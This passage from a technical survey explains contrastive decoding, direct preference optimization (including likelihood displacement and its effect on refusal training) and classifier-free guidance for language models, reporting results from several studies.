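### Why the method needs a plausibility rule

The method fails without step 2, the plausibility rule. At the same point in the Hawaii example, the token "NetMessage" has a probability of 3 in a billion under the strong model and 8 in 100 trillion under the weak one. Both are tiny, but the first is nearly 40,000 times the second, a higher ratio than "1961" gets. Without the rule, the method would therefore prefer "NetMessage" to "1961", which is the same fault as the zebra in the landlord example.

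The rule also prevents the opposite mistake. GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and, without the rule, worse tokens would outrank it. No other token can reach a tenth of 0.99, so the rule leaves "orn" as the only candidate and the contrast has no influence.

Li and colleagues tested the method with and without the rule, using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. Removing the rule cut the score from 0.92 to 0.01.

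### Choosing what to subtract

Contrastive decoding steers away from whatever the weak model does more of than the strong one, so nobody has to describe the unwanted concept. A negative prompt, by contrast, names the concept, and the anti-expert of Liu and colleagues learned it from toxic comments. Contrastive decoding is therefore convenient when a fault is hard to put into words, such as dull or rambling prose. But an operator can't target a particular fault, only pick a weak model and hope that the fault is among the differences.

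The choice of weak model therefore matters a lot. When Li and colleagues used the same model in both roles, the text was highly repetitive, because there was no contrast between the models to exploit. A weak model larger than the strong one also gave poor text. Within a family, the best pairing was the largest model with the smallest. But the weak model can be too weak. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, lowered the MAUVE score to 0.73. Its mistakes are too crude to resemble those of the strong model.

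Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, give a simple calculation that helps to explain this. Suppose that the strong model's logits are typically off by an amount ε, and the weak model's by k times as much. The program adds the contrast to the strong model's logits at some strength. If the two models always err in the same direction, the remaining error is

(1 − strength × (k − 1)) × ε

When the weak model makes the same error as the strong model but k times as large, a strength of 0.5 with k = 1.5 reduces the strong model's error from ε to 0.75ε. At k = 5, the subtraction overshoots and gives −ε, which is as large as the original error but in the opposite direction. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the subtraction adds the weak model's noise to the strong model's, and at k = 1.5 the error grows to about 1.68ε. A useful weak model therefore makes the same mistakes as the strong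 model, but moderately larger ones.

Some tasks may have no suitable weak model. Li and colleagues tried summarization, where the most probable outputs of small and large models are both good, and found that subtracting a small summarizer gave worse results than subtracting nothing.

### Early tests

Human judges in the original study preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling, a standard way of drawing tokens at random, 2.6 times as often for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Su and Xu (2022) soon compared it with a rival in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*. The rival, contrastive search, uses one model and penalizes tokens that resemble the text so far. Judges preferred it by about two to one on 150 prompts, although MAUVE ranked the methods the other way round. Su had helped to invent contrastive search, so this wasn't a disinterested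 test, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences in MAUVE. (A fall to 0.01 is another matter.)

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned to problems with right answers. They also restored the anchor:

new logit = strong logit + strength × (strong logit − weak logit)

As the strength grows, this approaches the original rule. The experiments used LLaMA models with 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and kept the plausibility rule. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the strong model alone solved 51.0%. Contrast raised this to 57.7% at a strength of 0.25 and 56.8% at 0.5, but lowered it to 44.6% at 1. When the weak model had 7 billion parameters instead, the results were worse than with no contrast.

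The gains did not come from better arithmetic. In a hand check of 100 problems, the share with arithmetic errors rose from 4% to 8%, while the combined share with missing steps or misunderstandings fell from 46% to 41%. These numbers are small, but a separate test of plain arithmetic also showed no benefit. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

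*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) argues that the subtraction predicts the logits of a model larger than either of the two models, rather than removing the weak model's faults.

Their theorem assumes that each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Multiplying the number of parameters by 10 then always changes that logit by the same amount, whatever the starting size. The theorem also uses a temperature T, a number that divides the weak model's logits before the subtraction:

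new logit = strong logit − weak logit ÷ T

If T is greater than 1, the result is (1 − 1/T) times the logit of a hypothetical model of size

(strong size^T ÷ weak size)^(1/(T − 1))

Take models of 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters and T = 2. The hypothetical size is 6.9 billion squared divided by 70 million, or about 680 billion. The reason is easy to see after some rearranging:

strong − ½ weak = ½ × (strong + (strong − weak))

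The strong model is about 99 times the size of the weak one. Adding the difference between their logits to the strong model's logit extends the line by another step of the same length, to a model about 99 times the size of the strong one. The factor of ½ makes the probabilities more even but doesn't change which token is most likely. At T = 4, the program extends the line by only a third of a step, to a model with about 32 billion parameters.

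This is why the two models should come from the same family. If they learned from different text, they differ in more than size, and the extrapolation exaggerates those other differences too. Chang, Peng and colleagues give the example of a weak model that mentions Biden more often than the strong one does. Subtracting the weak model's predictions then favours Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2020 to 2024.

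The theorem doesn't cover the original experiments, in which Li and colleagues set T to 0.5 or 1. As T falls toward 1, the hypothetical size grows without limit. The theorem does cover O'Brien and Lewis's formula, but their results suggest that the straight line holds only over a limited distance. For their two models, a strength of 0.25 corresponds to about 170 billion parameters and a strength of 1 to about 2.8 trillion. A real 2.8-trillion-parameter model, trained in the same way, should be no worse at grade-school maths than the 65-billion-parameter strong model, yet the score at strength 1 was more than six points below the strong model's.

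### Obvious blindness

The straight line fails most clearly on easy questions. Chang, Peng and colleagues use a question whose clues point to bees. A small model can already answer it correctly. A larger model also gives some weight to a rarer answer, "invertebrates", which is worse because many invertebrates can't fly. The logits below are invented, and the probabilities assume that these are the only two answers.

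| Answer | Strong logit | Weak logit | Strong − ½ weak | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Invertebrates | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Both models assign a higher logit to bees than to invertebrates, but contrastive decoding picks invertebrates. The logit for invertebrates rose by 4 between the small model and the large one, while the logit for bees rose by only 1 because it was already high. Contrastive decoding extrapolates both increases by another step, which puts invertebrates ahead. Chang, Peng and colleagues call this failure "obvious blindness".

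The plausibility rule doesn't prevent this failure, because the strong model assigns "invertebrates" 0.37 times the probability of "bees", well above the threshold of 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 would work here, but it would also discard many reasonable words elsewhere and leave the text with little variety. The same failure may have caused the drop in factual recall that O'Brien and Lewis found, since a small model also gets many common facts right.

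To fix this, Chang, Peng and colleagues propose asymptotic probability decoding, which replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off. They fit an exponential curve to each token's probabilities from several models of different sizes in one family, and use the level the curve approaches as their estimate for an infinitely large model. In the bees example, both answers become more probable as model size increases, but the mid-sized models' probabilities indicate that bees will remain the more probable answer.

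Fitting curves for every token during generation would be slow, so they fit them in advance and retrain the weak model until subtracting its logits from the strong model's gives probabilities that agree with the curves. The retrained model then replaces the original weak model, and generation takes no more compute than before.

They tested this on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, measuring the perplexity of the correct answers (lower is better). On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, perplexity was 2.26 for the strong model alone, 2.24 with ordinary contrastive decoding and 2.13 with the new method. The real 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 2.19. On a set of science questions, the new method did no better than ordinary contrastive decoding when the prompt contained only the question (7.77 against 7.74). It did clearly better when the prompt also contained the relevant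 facts, which made the questions easy (5.02 against 5.69). One would expect this pattern if obvious blindness was the problem.

In open-ended writing with another model, OPT, the share of names that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia articles fell from 36.0% to 32.3% at similar diversity, but the share of texts with severe repetition rose from 2.5% to 5.2%. The method also requires a family of models that includes very small ones, which many developers don't release.

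### Several weak models and earlier checkpoints

One weak model may not share all the strong model's faults. Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025), in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, subtract the average of several weak models' predictions from the strong model's, or penalize a token according to how many weak models rank it highly. With three weak models, the coherence score on news text rose from 0.52 to 0.57. Judges preferred the result to ordinary contrastive decoding for coherence in 57.6% of comparisons, but found no gain in fluency. Generation took nearly twice as long. Replacing one of the three with a model trained on toxic text raised a formality score for encyclopedia-style writing from 0.74 to 0.83. This restores some control over what the contrast removes, although they did not measure toxicity.

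Li and colleagues had suggested contrasting a model with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through its training. Tao and colleagues tried this with four small models. They fine-tuned each model for two passes through a data set and used the copy saved after the first pass as the weak model. Average accuracy on law, maths and logic rose by 0.45 to 3.03 percentage points, but two of the four models got slightly worse on maths on average.

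Tao and colleagues did better by first extrapolating the weights, moving the final model a little further in the direction that training had taken it. Contrasting this new model with the final one gave average gains of 1.03 to 3.85 points. Using the model from before any fine-tuning as the weak one often made results worse. They conclude that shared errors matter more here than a large gap in ability.

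Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, use a chatbot as the strong model and its checkpoint from before chat training as the weak one. The two models share most of their factual knowledge, which should cancel out and leave what chat training added. They used the pair to generate answers to 250,333 instructions, then trained other models on those answers. In all nine combinations of teacher and student, the students scored higher on two benchmarks of instruction-following than students trained on the chatbot's ordinary answers. Results on a third benchmark were mixed.

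A judge model rated the contrastive answers no better than the ordinary ones. Ichinose and colleagues argue that the contrastive answers are better training examples because they show more purely what chat training changed. Their mathematics supports this explanation. When the change in weights is small, a token's contrast is approximately how much its log-probability would rise if the weights moved again by the same amount in the same direction. The program therefore picks the tokens that more chat training of the same kind would favour most.

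### Whether the gains are real

The most serious doubts about contrastive decoding come from its use in models that answer questions about pictures. These models often mention objects that aren't there. A popular remedy runs the same model on the picture and on a version blurred with noise, then subtracts the second set of logits from the first. The second run is supposed to capture the model's habitual guesses, so that subtracting its logits removes those guesses. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) covers similar methods for sound, including one that leaves the recording out of the second run.

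Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested this remedy on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". On one set of photographs, it raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. But the model had been answering "yes" to only 39.2% of questions when "yes" was correct for half of them, and the noisy run produced "yes" even less often, so subtracting it only added more "yes" answers. On another set, where the model already answered "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Yin and colleagues then wrote a deliberately meaningless fix that changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two options were close, and it reached 89.6% accuracy on the first set.

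Their other explanation concerns the plausibility rule. When asked about a cell phone that wasn't in the picture, a model gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%, so a random draw would be wrong 8.8% of the time. The rule discards "yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, which removes the error before any subtraction. Many studies had compared contrastive decoding with this rule against random drawing without it. When Yin and colleagues applied the rule alone, it produced nearly all of the improvement on two of three question sets and more than half on the third.

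Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the criticism to captions. With random sampling, 57.4% of one model's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. The rate was 57.2% with the noisy-picture contrast, 53.4% with the plausibility rule alone, and 50.0% when the model always took the most probable token. Replacing the contrast with random numbers of similar size gave 51.4%, a lower rate than with the actual contrast.

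They also looked for the cause inside the model, using a simple classifier that reads its activations. The classifier could usually detect whether an object was in the picture, and did almost as well when the input was degraded. Both sides of the subtraction therefore contain this information, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels it.

These criticisms don't refute the results on maths problems. O'Brien and Lewis compared contrastive decoding with always taking the most probable token. The plausibility rule can't improve on that baseline, because it never removes the most probable token. When they had the model solve each problem 20 times and took the most common answer, the contrast raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%, while the rule alone didn't help. Here the weak model, with 1.5 billion parameters, is also worse at the problems than the strong one, with 65 billion, so the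 subtraction doesn't cancel the skill it is meant to amplify.

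## Training on chosen and rejected responses

Contrastive decoding has to run two models for every token it writes. Preference training avoids this by storing the contrast in the weights. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the chosen and rejected responses as its toward and away terms. Its anchor is a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. DPO became popular because it is simpler than the older procedure, which first trains a separate model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores.

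### The loss and its gradient

DPO gives every response a score:

score = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model)

The score is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The developer sets β, usually between 0.03 and 0.1 according to Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* The loss for one pair is

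loss = −log σ(chosen score − rejected score)

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Here it is the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the chosen response. At the start the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both scores are 0, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

Each training step changes the weights in proportion to

β × σ(rejected score − chosen score) × (chosen gradient − rejected gradient)

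A response's gradient is the change in the weights that raises its log-probability fastest. The last factor subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's, so it moves the weights toward producing the chosen response and away from producing the rejected one. The middle factor is the probability that DPO currently assigns to the wrong ordering. It is near 1 when the rejected response scores far above the chosen one and shrinks toward 0 as the chosen response's lead grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only narrowly right.

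β scales the whole step, but it also controls how soon the middle factor shrinks. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow about 22,000-fold before the scores differ by 1, and even then the middle factor is 0.27. (This is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of token probabilities.)

### What the loss leaves free

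The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 10%. Training might raise the chosen one to 50% and lower the rejected one to 1%, or it might lower both, to 5% and 0.1%. Either way, the chosen response ends up 50 times as likely as the rejected one, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. But in the second case, the chosen response is half as likely as before, and about 95% of the probability is on responses that nobody labelled.

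The reference model doesn't prevent this. Its probabilities are fixed, so they only add a constant to the gap. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a model minimizes the loss, it still does after you multiply the probability of every response in the data for a given prompt by the same factor and distribute the remaining probability among all other responses in any way.

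### The ideal solution is a ratio

If the data cover every possible response, that freedom disappears because the probabilities must add up to one. Pan and colleagues worked out which model minimizes the loss in this case, assuming that the chosen responses come from one distribution and the rejected responses independently from another.

There is a short way to derive their result. Take two responses, A and B, that occur together in a pair. Either A was drawn as the chosen response and B as the rejected one, or the other way round. The odds that A is the chosen one are

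(chosen(A) × rejected(B)) ÷ (chosen(B) × rejected(A))

where chosen(A) is the probability of drawing A as a chosen response, and so on. This equals A's chosen-to-rejected ratio divided by B's.

A loss of this form is lowest when the predicted odds match the true ones, a standard fact that Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, restate for DPO. DPO's predicted odds are e raised to the difference between the two scores. By the definition of the score, that is (trained(A) ÷ reference(A))^β divided by the same expression for B. The predicted and true odds agree for every pair if, up to a constant,

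(trained ÷ reference)^β = chosen ÷ rejected

Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives

trained probability ∝ reference probability × (chosen probability ÷ rejected probability)^(1/β)

This is the probability form of the general recipe, with a strength of 1/β. The usual values of β give strengths of about 10 to 33.

The landlord example also works as a training problem, with chosen words from the toward condition and rejected words from the away condition. With β = 1/3, the ideal model is the one calculated earlier for strength 3, which continues "The landlord was" with "kind" 68% of the time and "zebra" 32%. With β = 0.1, the strength is 10. "Zebra" then has a weight of 0.01 × 10^10, or 100 million, and "kind" has a weight of 0.50 × 3.5^10, or about 138,000. After rescaling, "zebra" has 99.9% of the probability.

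The model's odd preference for "zebra" correctly reflects its training data. "Zebra" is rare among the chosen words but ten times rarer among the rejected ones, so when "zebra" and "kind" appear in a pair, "zebra" is the chosen word 74% of the time. This happens because the two words in each pair come from different sources, not because anyone judged "zebra" the better word. Developers also build pairs from different sources when they have a model write the two responses from opposed descriptions. If both words came from one source and a person picked the better one, "zebra" would normally lose.

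Real training may end far from this solution. Pan and colleagues made only two passes through their data, with very small steps. In 1,000 pairs, "zebra" would be the chosen word about ten times and the rejected word about once, which is too few to establish a ratio of 10. Most whole responses occur only once, as either chosen or rejected, so their measured ratio is infinite or zero and the loss has no minimum. The result then depends on when training stops and on how the network generalizes to responses it hasn't seen. The ratio formula is best read as describing the direction in which DPO moves the model.

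### When preferring "No" produces "Yes"

Several groups had noticed that chosen responses often lose probability during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this "likelihood displacement" and asked where the probability goes. Earlier researchers had attributed the loss to models that were too small, interference between many training examples, or the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. To test these explanations, Razin, Malladi and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers.

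Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a short round of supervised training on the chosen answers, the model was trained with DPO on one randomly picked prompt. This was repeated ten times for each pair of answers. The table gives the average probability of the chosen answer before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable gainers |
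|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other spellings of "sure" |

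Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The size of the drop in the chosen response's probability doesn't distinguish the two. The probability of Llama's "Yes" fell almost to zero, but it moved to the same word with a leading space or a lowercase first letter, which a user wouldn't notice. The probability of OLMo's "No" fell by a similar amount, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The harmful cases arose when the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings. Skipping the supervised round, or replacing DPO with a related method, gave similar results.

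Their theory explains how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. A language model stores a vector for each token, called its unembedding, and computes the token's logit as the dot product of that vector and the final activation. To widen the gap between the logits of two tokens, training moves the final activation in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points in that direction. Some researchers go further and argue that DPO as a whole acts like a steering vector.

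Suppose each word's unembedding is a single number measuring how strongly the word expresses agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is −1 − (−2) = 1, so training moves the activation toward agreement. If the activation moves by 2 and nothing else changes, the logits change as follows.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
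|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | +2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| No | −1 | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | −2 | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

"No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 126 times as likely, so the loss has improved. But "Never" is a more emphatic "No", so moving away from it means moving toward "Yes". This example is greatly simplified, because real unembeddings have thousands of numbers and also change during training. Still, Razin and colleagues often found that most of the real difference vector pointed in directions unrelated to the chosen token.

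### Training a model to refuse

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each chatbot wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties.

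The training aimed only to make the models refuse, but it lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell about as much on prompts held out from training.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. The model was then learning to prefer one way of declining over another, much like "No" over "Never", and the probability that both refusals lost went to answers that complied. Refusal rates also fell when the model was trained on only the pairs with two refusals or only the pairs with two compliant answers. When it was trained on responses from many different models that human raters had labelled, the chosen responses gained probability and refusal rates held steady.

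Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, so displacement must often be harmless there. In open-ended conversation, a model has many other good answers it can give instead. An unsafe request has fewer good responses, so if training makes the model's usual refusals less likely, the nearest alternative may be a harmful answer.

### Why similar responses interfere

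Kim and colleagues prove that if training on one response had no effect on any other, DPO would raise a response's probability whenever it won more often in the data than the model predicted. A response that always wins could then never lose probability. Displacement therefore has to come from responses that share weights, and a formula in Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, shows how. Write C for the chosen response's gradient and R for the rejected one's, and let C·R measure their overlap. After one small step on a single pair, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

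chosen: C·C − C·R

rejected: C·R − R·R

If the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses, C and R, don't overlap, the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. If C has length 1, R has length 2 and they point in nearly the same direction, with an overlap of 1.6, the changes are −0.6 and −2.4, so both responses become less probable. The gap between them still widens, and it never narrows for the pair being trained, because the chosen response's change minus the rejected one's is the squared length of C − R, which can't be negative.

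The log-probability of the chosen response can fall only if R is longer than C. Jian and colleagues tracked a small Qwen model through training and found that the log-probability of the chosen response rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected response fell throughout. One plausible reason is that the log-probability of an unlikely response is more sensitive to changes in the weights, so R gets longer as training makes the rejected response less likely.

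This may also reconcile two results that seem to conflict. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. They saw many chosen responses become less likely only when they took a step on a set of pairs at once, and they attribute this to spillover between similar responses. Razin and colleagues trained on one pair for longer and saw displacement without any other pairs. Both causes can operate in ordinary training.

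Computing gradients for every pair is expensive, so Razin and colleagues use a cheaper measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). They add up the model's final activations over all positions of the chosen response, do the same for the rejected response, and calculate

CHES = (chosen sum · rejected sum) − (chosen sum · chosen sum)

This score has the same form as the expression for the chosen response, but with activations in place of gradients and the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. They derived it from a simplified model of training in which activations can change freely, then tested it on real models. They took groups of 512 pairs at five levels of the score from each of two large preference data sets and trained a model on each group. The chosen responses lost more probability at each higher level, and gained probability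 at the lowest. Earlier work had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, but this didn't predict displacement, and neither did comparing only the last activations.

Researchers agree less about where the lost probability goes. Jian and colleagues argue that it goes mainly to the response that was already most likely. They trained a Qwen model on five correct and five incorrect answers to 11 × 12, leaving the model's most likely answer out of the data. Training raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. Razin and colleagues instead find that the gain in a token's log-probability depends on how well its unembedding aligns with the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The two accounts are compatible, since the same gain in log-probability adds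 far more probability to a token at 10% than to one at 0.001%. Probability should therefore rise most for responses that were already likely and also align with that difference.

### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because a long rejected response tends to raise the score. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rates of both models. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the rates again. Calculating the scores takes only one run of the model over the data. The main drawback is losing at least 85% of the pairs. Most of the pairs discarded in this experiment probably taught little about whether to refuse, but in other settings a developer may want these subtle comparisons between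 similar answers.

Another common fix adds a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. In the same experiment, this prevented the drop but increased refusals less than filtering did. The smaller increase may be because the term also trains the model to imitate every chosen response, including the better of two harmful answers.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the away term instead. They multiply the rejected score by a factor f slightly below 1:

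loss = −log σ(chosen score − f × rejected score)

If both scores fall by the same amount, ordinary DPO's loss doesn't change. With f = 0.95, the loss rises, which discourages lowering both scores. With f above 1, the loss falls, so training can keep reducing it by lowering both scores indefinitely. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

The drawback is a smaller gap between the chosen and rejected responses. For one step, the gain in the chosen response's log-probability over ordinary DPO is provably (1 − f) times a quantity that depends on the overlap between the two gradients. The change in a smoothed measure of how often the model ranks the pair correctly is also provably (1 − f) times a second quantity. On test data, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7%. A model trained with f = 0.95 predicted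 the chosen responses better than one trained with DPO, with a perplexity of 4.5 instead of 19.0.

It is less clear whether DPO-Shift also improves the model's answers. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of f, some of which changed during training, on a standard test of conversation. Seven beat DPO on Llama 3-8B, where the best scored 6.74 against DPO's 6.51. Three beat it on Qwen 2-7B, where the best scored 7.04 against 6.88. When a judge model also saw the reference answer, it consistently preferred DPO-Shift for f close to 1, but that comparison favors answers that resemble the chosen responses, and DPO-Shift increases that resemblance.

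Jian and colleagues continue supervised training during DPO. Before each preference update, an inner loop of supervised steps estimates how well the model could still reproduce the chosen responses. The preference update then includes a penalty for falling short of that level, and another when the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's, which is when the chosen response's probability can fall. On grade-school maths problems, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 44.3% after supervised training alone, 35.4% after ordinary DPO and 49.3% with the new method. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the scores were 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. The inner loop multiplies the number of training steps, and the method adds several settings to tune. Both models are very small. Ordinary DPO also lowered both models' scores, so the results don't show how much the method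 would add to a DPO run that worked.

### What the pairs have to supply

DPO assumes that the two responses in a pair differ in the quality that matters. Yang and colleagues give examples from UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, where this is doubtful. In one pair, both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds that Dan is the protagonist, so the model learns to add a detail of little value. In another, both responses are the single word "Female," so the two gradients cancel and the model learns nothing.

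It also assumes that a single score per response can explain all the comparisons. If people prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by three to one, then scores imply that they prefer A to C by nine to one. If they actually prefer A to C by only three to one, no set of scores fits, although the majority preferences still form a consistent order. Wills and colleagues measure how far a set of preferences departs from this rule and prove that, under some conditions, the departure sets a minimum error that no larger model can remove. They also show that a model close to the lowest possible loss will usually have raised the probability of the better response relative to the worse one in each pair. As they point out, this doesn't establish that its answers have improved, because both responses may have become less likely.

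Good chosen responses matter more than bad rejected ones, at least for general quality. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels, then trained on different combinations. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers. When the chosen responses came from the best level, DPO raised the score to between 33.6 and 36.5, whichever level the rejected responses came from. When the rejected responses came from the worst level, moving the chosen responses from the second-lowest level to the best increased the score from 25.8 to 36.5. Kim and colleagues improved the chosen responses by sampling new ones from the model and keeping those that a reward model scored highest. After two rounds, the resulting model beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 58.6% of comparisons, but each round required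 generating and scoring a new set of responses.

The remaining assumption is that the probability taken from a rejected response moves to good ones. Pan and colleagues describe a setting where this matters little, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model as it trains. A model can't raise the probability of all its own outputs at once, so the gradients of its samples average out to zero. When β is small, the term that pushes away from rejected responses therefore almost vanishes, leaving ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses plus a mild pull toward the reference model. In their tests the two kinds of training gave nearly the same results, 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback prompts. This cancellation didn't apply to the refusal experiment, where each rejected response was the worse of two samples from the model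 before training, and DPO kept pushing against the same ones as the model changed.

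## Two opposed descriptions given to one language model

A developer who can describe a concept in words can give one language model two prompts, one asking for the wanted behaviour and the other for the unwanted behaviour. In contrastive decoding, the second prompt replaces a second model, and a program contrasts the model's predictions under the two prompts at every token. For preference training, the developer uses the prompts once, to generate pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

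### Guidance for text

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried the formula over from image generators almost unchanged:

new log-probability = negative + strength × (prompt − negative)

Here "prompt" and "negative" are the log-probabilities that the model gives a token after each of the two texts. The negative prompt is again both the anchor and the away term. Unlike an image generator, a language model needs no special training to run without a prompt, because it can continue any text, including one with the prompt removed.

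In the simplest version, the away run lacks the prompt. At a strength of 1.5, this raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, from 73.6% to 81.3%. It lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 56.0% to 52.7%, and three larger LLaMA models showed the same pattern, possibly because the last word of a passage depends on the passage itself, while a trivia answer comes from memory. A small code-writing model solved 11.0% of programming problems at the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at 2. When it had 100 attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems at every strength above 1, probably because guidance makes the attempts more alike.

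Sanchez and colleagues also tried a real negative prompt. Small chatbots of the time often ignored changes to their system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The default system prompt of one of them, GPT4All, ended by asking for "an appropriate response", and an edited version asked for "a sad response" instead. With the default as the negative prompt, nearly everything in the two texts cancelled except the word that mattered. At a strength of 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons, and they found it just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance declined from a strength of 4. (The 611 votes covered six strengths, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.)

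Guidance runs the network twice per token, which takes about as much computation as running a model twice the size. Sanchez and colleagues therefore compared guidance with the larger model on nine benchmarks. Guidance did better on two, the larger model did better on two, and the other five showed no significant difference.

### Following system prompts

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and added the plausibility rule from contrastive decoding. In most of their tests, the away run had no system prompt. They also trained a version of the model to follow system prompts, first on good examples and then with DPO. The table shows the percentage of test cases passed, with a guidance strength of 1.5.

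| Test | Original | Original, guided | Trained | Trained, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rules about format and wording | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Staying on task after distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Guarding an access code against attackers | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Handwritten requests, many in conflict with the system prompt | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

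Guidance helped the original model, especially on the first two tests, but training helped it more. Guidance added almost nothing to the trained model, and the differences in the last two columns are all well within the margin of error. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies whatever mechanism the model already has for prioritizing the system prompt. If so, a model that already gives it high priority would gain less from guidance.

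Sanchez and colleagues expected guidance to resemble training on instructions, and compared a guided base model with a version trained on instructions. Both concentrated their probability on fewer words than the unguided base model did, but the two sets of words were largely different. Guidance and training may therefore not do the same thing inside the model.

### Opposed prompts for safety

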